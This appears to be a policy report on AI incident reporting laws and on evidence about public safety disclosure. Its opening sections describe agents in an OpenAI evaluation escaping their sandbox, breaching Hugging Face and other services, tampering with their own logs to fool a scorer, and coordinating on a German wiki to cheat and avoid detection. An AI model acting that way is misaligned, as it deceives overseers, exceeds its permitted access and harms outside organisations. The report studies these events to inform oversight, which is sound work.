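One legal condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had published whether the agents tried to hide their actions, and the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the problems. The evidence for deception became much stronger on August 26, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their analysis. Forlini reported their finding that the agents had altered records of their earlier activity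 and put great effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions. The purpose was to get the automated scorer to accept their solutions as legitimate. A lawyer could still argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test rather than evading the developer's monitoring, but that argument is weaker if staff rely on the same logs to supervise the agents.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this element was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit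 the deceptive behaviour itself, and a test of hacking skill would not automatically be one.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. A breach with limited financial damage is also far less severe than an event that kills more than 50 people. However, the law lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

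The law requires a report only if all three elements are present, so moderate doubts about each can make it unlikely that a report was required. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court would find deception, a 70% chance that it would place the deception outside the test's design, and a 30% chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If those judgements are independent, the chance that the law required a report is about 17%.

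A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the breach fell below the threshold, 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of tampering. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

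Arnold and Llerena object that the test is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, until someone investigates, and a reporting rule is supposed to produce that information. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change outsiders' understanding of the risks, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure. The Hugging Face breach would easily have met their standard. But a company could also read such a broad standard in its own favour, which is one reason they want an agency to have the power to refine it.

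A legal duty to report might have added little in this case. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its short, confidential report would have been due on August 4. Two weeks before that deadline, OpenAI published more than the form requires. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

### What the voluntary account left out

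OpenAI described its July 21 statement as preliminary. Three days later, the company faced growing calls to say more, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. It added seven bullet points on July 28, at about the time Hugging Face released a 23-page report on the same attack. Forlini (2026) emphasized this contrast in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on August 26.

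Arnold and Llerena had listed questions that the first statement left open. The August publications answered several of them, and some of the answers were embarrassing.

| Question | July 21 statement | Known by August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly did OpenAI notice? | Its security team found anomalous activity; no dates | It made the connection nine days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers |
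| Had there been warnings? | No mention | Staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May; an alert on June 27 did not stop the tests |
| Did the agents reach other outside services? | No mention | Yes, including an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal |
| How far did they get inside OpenAI? | They moved through the research environment | They gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets |
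| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | To get the answers to the test | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to METR and Redwood |
| What had the researchers told them to do? | A general description | The exact prompt was still unpublished |

The most important omission from the first statement was the earlier warnings. By August it was clear that some staff had seen the problem seven weeks earlier, and that the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. Without those facts, a reader of the first statement could have concluded that OpenAI had been careful and could not have foreseen the escape. OpenAI also admitted that it had not been running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. Its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging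 Face.

OpenAI set limits on the outside review. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. The review covered June 26 to July 13 according to Mission Local, or July 7 to 13 according to Forlini. Both periods ended before July 19, when the agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster.

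METR praised OpenAI for supplying about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and the finding about log tampering shows how valuable that access was. But David Krueger of the University of Montreal said in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to giving plane crash investigators a few days to read thousands of pages of logs after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

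### The incidents that came out later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. On July 23, staff began to review 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The company reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

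A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and in most runs they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (alignment is the attempt to make models do what people intend). Its account contains no sign that a model set out to deceive the company, so California's deception category would be even harder to apply here than to the Hugging Face breach.

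On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and it too blamed a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The confirmation followed a leak to The Information, which had reported earlier that day, citing unnamed sources, that the model had altered the company's internal systems (The News, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*).

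The next case took longer to emerge. From May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers, as a message board to swap ways to cheat on their tasks and avoid detection. A moderator began deleting their pages in June. In late August, outside researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agents found more than 15,000 of their edits, and Reuters published the story on September 4. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. By September 9, researchers were reporting that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

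OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, and Anthropic disclosed its three incidents six days after finding them. Those delays are short, given that US law didn't require either company to publish. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI disclosed its role, and a competitor had just brought such failures into the news when Anthropic disclosed its own. OpenAI disclosed the wiki incident only after somebody else did.

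OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. It promised to publish a framework within weeks. According to Seetharaman and Satter's sources, officials kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face incident, and people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. If the sources are right, publicity about the first incident gave the company a reason to hide the second.

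### Europe's report on the wiki

On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) adds that officials were investigating further. The date of the report would show whether the European reporting duty had worked. If OpenAI filed in August, European officials knew about the incident before the press did, but if it filed after Reuters called, the duty added little to what journalists had already achieved.

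It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The duties in Article 55 apply only when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never meant to release. If the law therefore does not cover such models, Europe's wider definition of a serious incident would not apply to some of the most capable ones.

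Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, Nolan reported. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, then asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The contrast is suggestive, but without a date for the European report, it is unclear whether OpenAI had already reported to the EU when it refused to answer the congressmen.

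### What followed from publicity, and what from law

Anthropic's review is the best evidence that publication prevents or uncovers failures. It began two days after OpenAI's public statement; a confidential report to California would not have reached Anthropic. The review found three victims, at least two of whom did not know anything had happened.

Publicity also brought in officials with the power to demand answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, Axios reported, and California's opened an investigation. The Next Web counts 15 states that told the company to preserve evidence. These officials used general legal powers, and they did not learn of the case from an AI incident report.

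Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The extension would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the wiki, which anyone could edit and held no obvious secrets. OpenAI made the proposal two weeks before the public heard about the wiki.

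According to CalMatters, Governor Newsom's September 18 order on wider reporting was also a response to public alarm. SB 53 contributed to the order mainly because it did not apply to the break-ins.

Public disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic revealed the break-ins, and the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to investigate the companies. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both could open that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the investigations could end early.

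It is harder to say what caused the companies' pauses. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym tests on July 19, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, each before telling the public about its own failure. These look like ordinary reactions to discovering a problem. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training in August came after a month of bad press, but the company also had reason to worry about the hacking skills of Astra, its next model. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the company's decision in November to delay training its next model. No reporting law required any of these pauses.

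### What employees and outside reviewers can reveal

Unnamed OpenAI employees were another source for the wiki story. According to Nolan, they told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but would have done little for employees in that position.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who tells the authorities that their company may have violated it, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or departing from its published safety framework. Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, and that danger must come from a catastrophic risk as the law defines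 it. The law does not cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety.

California law would have protected an OpenAI engineer who disclosed the wiki incident in August only if the engineer had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken its own framework or misled the public, or that the agents posed a catastrophic danger. OpenAI's silence was not in itself a violation, because the state did not require the company to report the incident. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues, so it would not have protected a call to a journalist.

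Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who used it, and brief the board on the disclosures every quarter. That could get a warning past a manager who wants to ignore it. The state's penalty for retaliation is weak, at no more than $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, because the employee can seek damages and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

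On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

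An outsider cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator an accurate picture. METR is a private organisation and is not on LawAI's list of protected recipients, so SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported a concern to it instead of to the authorities. Whatever OpenAI's motives were, its remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an outside reviewer.

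Information that reviewers learn in private can change their conclusions. Anthropic judged in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

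METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But a regulator, customer or journalist with only the public version would have rated the monitoring too highly.

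## Has publishing safety records made companies safer?

Publishing safety records has made some organisations safer. Injuries at American mines fell by about 13% after their owners had to put safety records in their financial reports, and violations at water utilities fell by about a third after the utilities had to report to customers every year. Laws that make companies tell people when their data has been stolen have achieved much less.

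These estimates come from natural experiments, in which a new rule or an arbitrary cutoff exposes some organisations to more publicity than similar ones. Researchers need this comparison because safety may improve for other reasons. A company that files fewer reports may have become less candid rather than safer, so the most convincing studies measure something the company doesn't control, such as an inspector's findings.

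### Mine-safety records in financial filings

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a clause on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Mine owners that are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must now include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what they must report: specified violations and orders, the related penalties and legal actions, and deaths. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must generally file a separate notice within four business days.

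The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects the mines, had already been publishing this information online since 2000, usually posting new findings within a day. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore measure the effect of moving public information to a place where more people see it.

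Christensen and colleagues compared 2,726 mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with 23,533 mines whose owners were not, from 2002 to 2013. The two groups had followed similar trends before the disclosure law. Afterwards, citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the registered owners' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. A typical mine in the registered group went from about eight citations per 100 hours of inspection to about seven. The safety improvement came with lower output per hour of work at coal mines, which the researchers estimated added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

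Investors were the ones who acted on the disclosures. When a company reported an imminent-danger order to the SEC, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings that quarter. Funds that promised socially responsible investment sold the most. Investors reacted more strongly to orders that companies reported to the SEC than to orders that appeared only on the Mine Safety and Health Administration's website.

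Investors probably reacted to old information because it had been hard to use. MSHA's database listed individual mines, often under the name of a subsidiary, and the average registered owner had about 24 mines. Anyone who wanted a company's overall record had to find out which mines it owned and add up the figures. The new filings gave the combined figures. Senior managers also had to certify the safety record in these filings every quarter, which may have drawn their own attention to it.

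The study's main weakness is that it counts a violation only if an inspector writes a citation. An inspector who knows that a severe citation will appear in a financial report might downgrade it. Christensen and colleagues found no rise in the milder citations that owners don't have to list, which is evidence against downgrading. The fall in injuries is also evidence against it, though mine operators report injuries to MSHA themselves and could have reported fewer.

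Public anger after the disaster may also have put more pressure on companies with shareholders. But deadly accidents in 2006 had led to a safety law for all mines, and the two groups had responded to that law in the same way. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* summarises the later journal version, which also found fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

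### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Publicity about one employer can also change how others behave. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of American workplaces each year. In May 2009, OSHA set common rules for publicising inspection findings. If an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others, the regional office would send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications.

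The releases named the employer and described the hazards in detail. OSHA had already used a cutoff in some regions. When it fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 in April 2009, the local newspaper ran the story on the day of the press release.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff as an experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. Johnson compared what happened afterwards at nearby workplaces in the same sector. In the 2017 draft, a press release led to 73% fewer violations at those within five kilometres. OSHA also had fewer serious accidents to investigate there. Employers cannot easily hide these accidents, because they involve a death or send several workers to hospital.

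According to the published version, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft put the number at "at least 40" and called this conservative. The estimate evidently depends a lot on the method, but a press release is much cheaper than even 40 inspections.

Workers appear to have been the ones holding companies to account. Violations fell only where unions were strong, even at workplaces there without a union. Where labour is well organised, workers who read about a dangerous employer nearby can more easily demand safer conditions or higher pay from their own. In its summary of Johnson's study, the American Economic Association warns that press releases might be less effective now that unions are weaker and local newspapers are struggling.

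The hardest question to settle is whether employers feared their workers or OSHA. A press release embarrasses one company, but other managers in the area also learn from it that inspectors are active and what they are looking for. The difference between places with strong and weak unions doesn't settle this, because organised workers may complain to OSHA more readily, and a complaint can trigger an inspection. If employers mainly feared inspections, press releases from an agency that rarely inspects would achieve little.

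In either case, the employers that improved were not the ones in the news. Anthropic fit this pattern in July 2026, when it searched its own test records after OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

### Water reports sent to customers

A 1996 law required American community water utilities to produce an annual report on their water quality, including any violations of health standards. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to them, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online. Smaller utilities could publish it in a newspaper instead, and the smallest only had to supply it on request.

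Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Utilities large enough to have to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%. Their severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

A later national study, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead's *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), supports the finding. It used records of more than 46,000 utilities from 1990 to 2001 and found that health violations fell by about 33%. The improvement lasted for at least the four years observed. Utilities that had to mail their reports did not clearly improve more than those that only had to publish them, which suggests that requiring a report mattered more than how many people it reached.

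It is hard to find a forum that acted on these reports. Customers could not switch supplier, because nearly all the utilities were local monopolies. They could buy bottled water, but people drink only a small fraction of the tap water they pay for, so the utilities would have lost little revenue. Voters could have put pressure on public utilities, but Baker and colleagues found no difference in utilities' responses between richer and poorer areas, or between areas with different politics. They think the most likely explanation is that utilities found problems in their own operations by measuring and reporting their results, and then fixed them.

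If they are right, a duty to compile a clear record can improve safety even if few people read it. That would weaken the case for publishing the record, since a utility would learn just as much from a report it sent only to an official. But the study can't separate the effect of compiling a report from the effect of publishing it, because every utility that compiled one also had to make it available to customers. A manager may check the figures more carefully if a journalist could ask about them.

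The data are weaker than those on mines in two respects. All the utilities had to start reporting at the same time, so the national estimate depends heavily on comparing the years before and after. Utilities also collect their own water samples, and earlier research had found some taking extra samples to stay under a limit on bacteria. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the details were in paper files at state offices. They did check whether utilities were adding more disinfectant, which kills bacteria but can create chemicals that may cause cancer, and found no sign of it.

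Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. These gaps should create a false appearance of improvement only if they grew after the reports began, or grew more at some kinds of utility than at others.

### Letters about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring companies to notify people whose personal data had been exposed. Legislators hoped that people would protect themselves and that companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers can compare early adopters with late ones.

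*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used data from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches an average of 6.1%. An early version with data up to 2007 had found a reduction of about 2%, according to Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. That was too small to distinguish from chance, and a trade publication ran a headline saying that breach laws don't reduce identity theft. Shostack objected in *Please read more carefully* that the data might not have been good enough to detect an effect.

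The later estimate was also uncertain. A full draft by Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7%, with a plausible range from about 2% to 10%. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones. The figures came from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which many victims never file.

Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft because counting known breaches would have misled them. Companies had little reason to announce breaches before the laws, so the laws themselves increased the number of known breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, did count breaches from 2005 to 2019, using the records of a non-profit that tracks them. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. They found a decrease in identity theft up to 2010, but none over the whole period.

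The result for identity theft suggests that the early benefit wore off. The result for breaches is harder to interpret, because a law can reduce the number of breaches while increasing the share that becomes public. Suppose a state had 100 breaches a year and half became public. If a law cut the number to 80 and raised the public share to 62.5%, researchers would count 50 breaches both before and after the law.

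Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, explains some of the conflicting results by examining the laws' provisions separately. Kesari compared each state with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the law changed. A basic duty to notify customers reduced reports of identity theft by about 3% to 5%. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, as did applying the law to encrypted data. Reports rose by about 5% after states made companies send letters even about breaches the companies considered low-risk.

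That increase may partly reflect people who received a letter, checked their accounts and complained about thefts they would otherwise have missed. But it is also consistent with people ignoring warnings when they get too many. Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored a breach letter. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted free credit monitoring.

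Customers don't seem to punish companies much either. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied the American hardware chain Home Depot, which lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. They used weekly debit-card sales at 302 stores in the 20 weeks around the news. They compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with the other 114, where customers couldn't switch as easily.

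Sales at the stores close to a rival did not fall relative to the others. The sales estimate alone can't rule out a loss of around 15%, but Hydari and colleagues measured store visits more precisely, and their results make a fall of much more than 5% look unlikely. Their method would miss a boycott that affected both groups of stores equally. Still, there is no sign that shoppers went elsewhere, even though the company was named, news coverage was heavy and a competitor was often nearby.

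Regulators are probably better placed than customers to hold companies accountable for data breaches. A state official who receives a notice can investigate the company and recover money for its customers, which a shopper can't do. Kesari's results suggest that notifying officials as well is more effective than only sending customers a letter.

### A public audit of face-analysis products

The best-known test of publicity about AI products is Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by researchers that did not rely on companies' own reports. It measured how often commercial software misjudged the gender of people in a set of photographs. It named the three companies tested, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, and showed that the errors were concentrated among women with darker skin.

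In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%.

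The comparison suggests that naming a company made it act, and that rivals left out of the first audit felt less pressure. In the workplaces Johnson studied, by contrast, neighbours improved without being named. They knew that OSHA could inspect them next and announce the result, whereas Amazon had no particular reason to expect academics to test its software.

The evidence is fairly thin because it covers only five companies. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos at the time of the first audit, so it is unknown whether they had improved too. The companies also knew which kinds of photograph the auditors had used, and could have improved their software on those without making it equally reliable elsewhere. The auditors questioned the companies and judged the results, but had no power to punish them. The study cannot show whether the companies were more worried about buyers, journalists or their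 own engineers.

This is evidence about publicity, but it doesn't show what happens when companies report their own errors. Outsiders chose the photographs and counted the mistakes, so the companies could not misclassify an error or leave it out. They could do both under a law that required them to publish their own failures.

### What the successes have in common

Four features are common among the cases where publication worked, though not all of the cases have every one.

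| Record | Is the failure hard to hide? | Is the organisation named? | Is there a comparable figure? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine filings | Yes, inspectors look for it | Yes | Yes, citations and injuries | Investors |
| Workplace press releases | Yes, inspectors look for it | Yes | Partly, the size of the penalty | Workers |
| Water reports | Mostly, but utilities take the samples | Yes | Yes, violations of fixed limits | No forum clearly did |
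| Face-analysis audit | Yes, outsiders run the test | Yes | Yes, errors on the same photographs | Unclear |
| Breach letters | Often not | Yes | No | Customers, who mostly didn't; regulators, where they had to be told |

Naming a company is clearly not enough, because breach letters do that too. The most important difference may be who decides that a failure has occurred. Inspectors wrote the citations in mine owners' filings and the penalties in OSHA's press releases, and academics scored the face-analysis software. A company that loses data usually has to find the breach itself and then decide whether the law covers it.

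Safety figures that can be compared across companies let readers tell a bad company from an unlucky one. An investor can compare two mine owners' citations, but a customer who receives a letter about one data breach can't tell from it whether a competitor would have been safer. Published figures also give managers a target, which can be dangerous if the figure is easier to improve than the safety it is meant to measure. For example, a surgeon can lower a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

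The water reports don't fit well with the idea that someone must be able to act on the information, because they produced one of the largest improvements without any visible pressure from customers or voters. Perhaps an audience matters less when the organisation has fixed standards to meet and the reports show its managers where it is falling short. The list of features is also a hypothesis, drawn from a handful of studies after their results were known. Studies that find an effect may be easier to publish, so the successes could be over-represented.

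### Which of these features do AI incident reports have?

Frontier developers must file reports in California, and will soon have to in New York and Illinois, but these reports are confidential or published only as an anonymous annual summary. The investors who reacted to mine owners' filings and the workers who read about a dangerous employer could not have acted on such limited information.

Some types of failure are harder to hide than others. A death is likely to come to light through a family, a hospital or a court. Victims may not notice an intrusion, and those that Anthropic reached hadn't. If a model deceives its developer during internal work, there may be nobody outside the company who could find out. No agency sends inspectors into AI companies as MSHA sends them into mines, so only the company would know about many failures.

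Comparable figures are also missing, because companies don't publish the usage data needed to turn incident counts into rates. For the largest developers, the counts would also be too small to compare. If one developer averages one reportable incident a year and another averages two, and the incidents are independent, there is about a 40% chance in any given year that the more dangerous developer will report no more incidents than the safer one.

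Some audiences, including state attorneys general and business customers, have the power to act on these records. But shoppers kept going to Home Depot, which is a reason not to rely on ordinary users, who may have less choice and less understanding of what went wrong.

The success of the mining rule might suggest requiring companies to report AI failures in their financial filings. This already happens partly, because companies registered with the SEC must disclose material risks, including those from AI. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these filings reflect actual harm. They sorted 1,901 incidents from public databases by type of risk, then checked whether the company involved had mentioned that type before the incident or in its next filing.

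In half of the cases, the company did not mention the risk in its filings before or after the incident. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security attacks, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not mention such a risk in its filings before or afterwards. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

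Even these results may overstate how much the companies disclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned the general type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a broad statement about the company's AI as a whole. They used language models to classify the incidents and filings, although human checks mostly confirmed the classifications.

The mining rule has no materiality test, so an owner must list a severe citation even if no investor would care about it. Under a rule about material risks, an AI company can comply by writing "our AI may produce harmful output" every year, without disclosing how often it did. An AI company's filing would resemble a mine owner's only if the law specified which events to list and someone else had already recorded them. The mining rule applies only to companies that file with the SEC, so Christensen and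 colleagues could use the other mines as a comparison.

Repeated outside tests, like those of Raji and Buolamwini, would have more of the features that helped elsewhere. They name the company, and because researchers put the same questions to every product, they can compare the results without data on how much each product is used. These tests suit products that a researcher can buy, such as hiring software or a public chatbot, but they would not cover the unreleased research models that OpenAI was testing when the attack on Hugging Face happened.

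For those models, the independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may be the closest equivalent to a mine inspector's citation. If auditors reported failures to comply with the law in the same format for every developer, readers could compare developers' records, unless too much was redacted from the published copies.

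## How do organisations change their reports when the reports can hurt them?

Organisations leave failures out of their records more often than they lie about them. American hospitals failed to record most of the harm that investigators found in patients' charts, and makers of medical devices filed hundreds of thousands of reports late. After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons there operated on healthier patients. Companies that fear punishment for saying too little may publish so many general warnings that readers can't tell which companies are really at risk.

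Some of these gaps are innocent. Lawsuits and penalties can also make a report costly, even when the public never sees it.

### Harm that nobody wrote down

The clearest evidence on detection comes from hospitals, because investigators looked for harm themselves before checking who had reported it. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had physicians review the records of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008. All were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. HHS OIG estimated that medical care had harmed 27% of Medicare patients in hospital that month. About half of those harmed suffered something serious, such as a longer stay, permanent disability or death. The others needed treatment but had no lasting harm.

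HHS OIG then asked the hospitals which of these events their staff had reported internally. Staff had reported about 14%, according to its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. They did not consider another 61% reportable, often because they thought the harm was an expected side effect. They commonly reported events like the remaining 25%, but had not reported these.

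About half the states also ran their own reporting systems. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) traced the 35 events in its sample that state rules required hospitals to report.

| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| The state required a report | 35 |
| Staff recorded the event in the hospital's own system | 4 |
| The hospital reported it to the state | 3 |

In 31 of the 32 missing cases, the hospital had no record that its staff had recognised an event. HHS OIG concluded that cases went unreported mainly because hospitals failed to identify the harm, and seldom because they neglected to report harm they knew about.

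That conclusion doesn't entirely clear the hospitals. Six of the missing events contributed to a death, and others required life-sustaining treatment, so staff knew something was wrong with the patient but didn't call it an incident. People who expect blame have a reason to regard a bad outcome as an ordinary complication, though the records can't show whether expecting blame influenced these staff. Training probably mattered too. The three events the hospitals did report were an allergic reaction, a fall and a pressure sore, all common targets of hospital safety campaigns.

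HHS OIG later repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. Its July 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had no record of 49% of the 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider the event to be harm. The later study also counted events that other monitoring systems had picked up, so its results do not necessarily show that hospitals improved.

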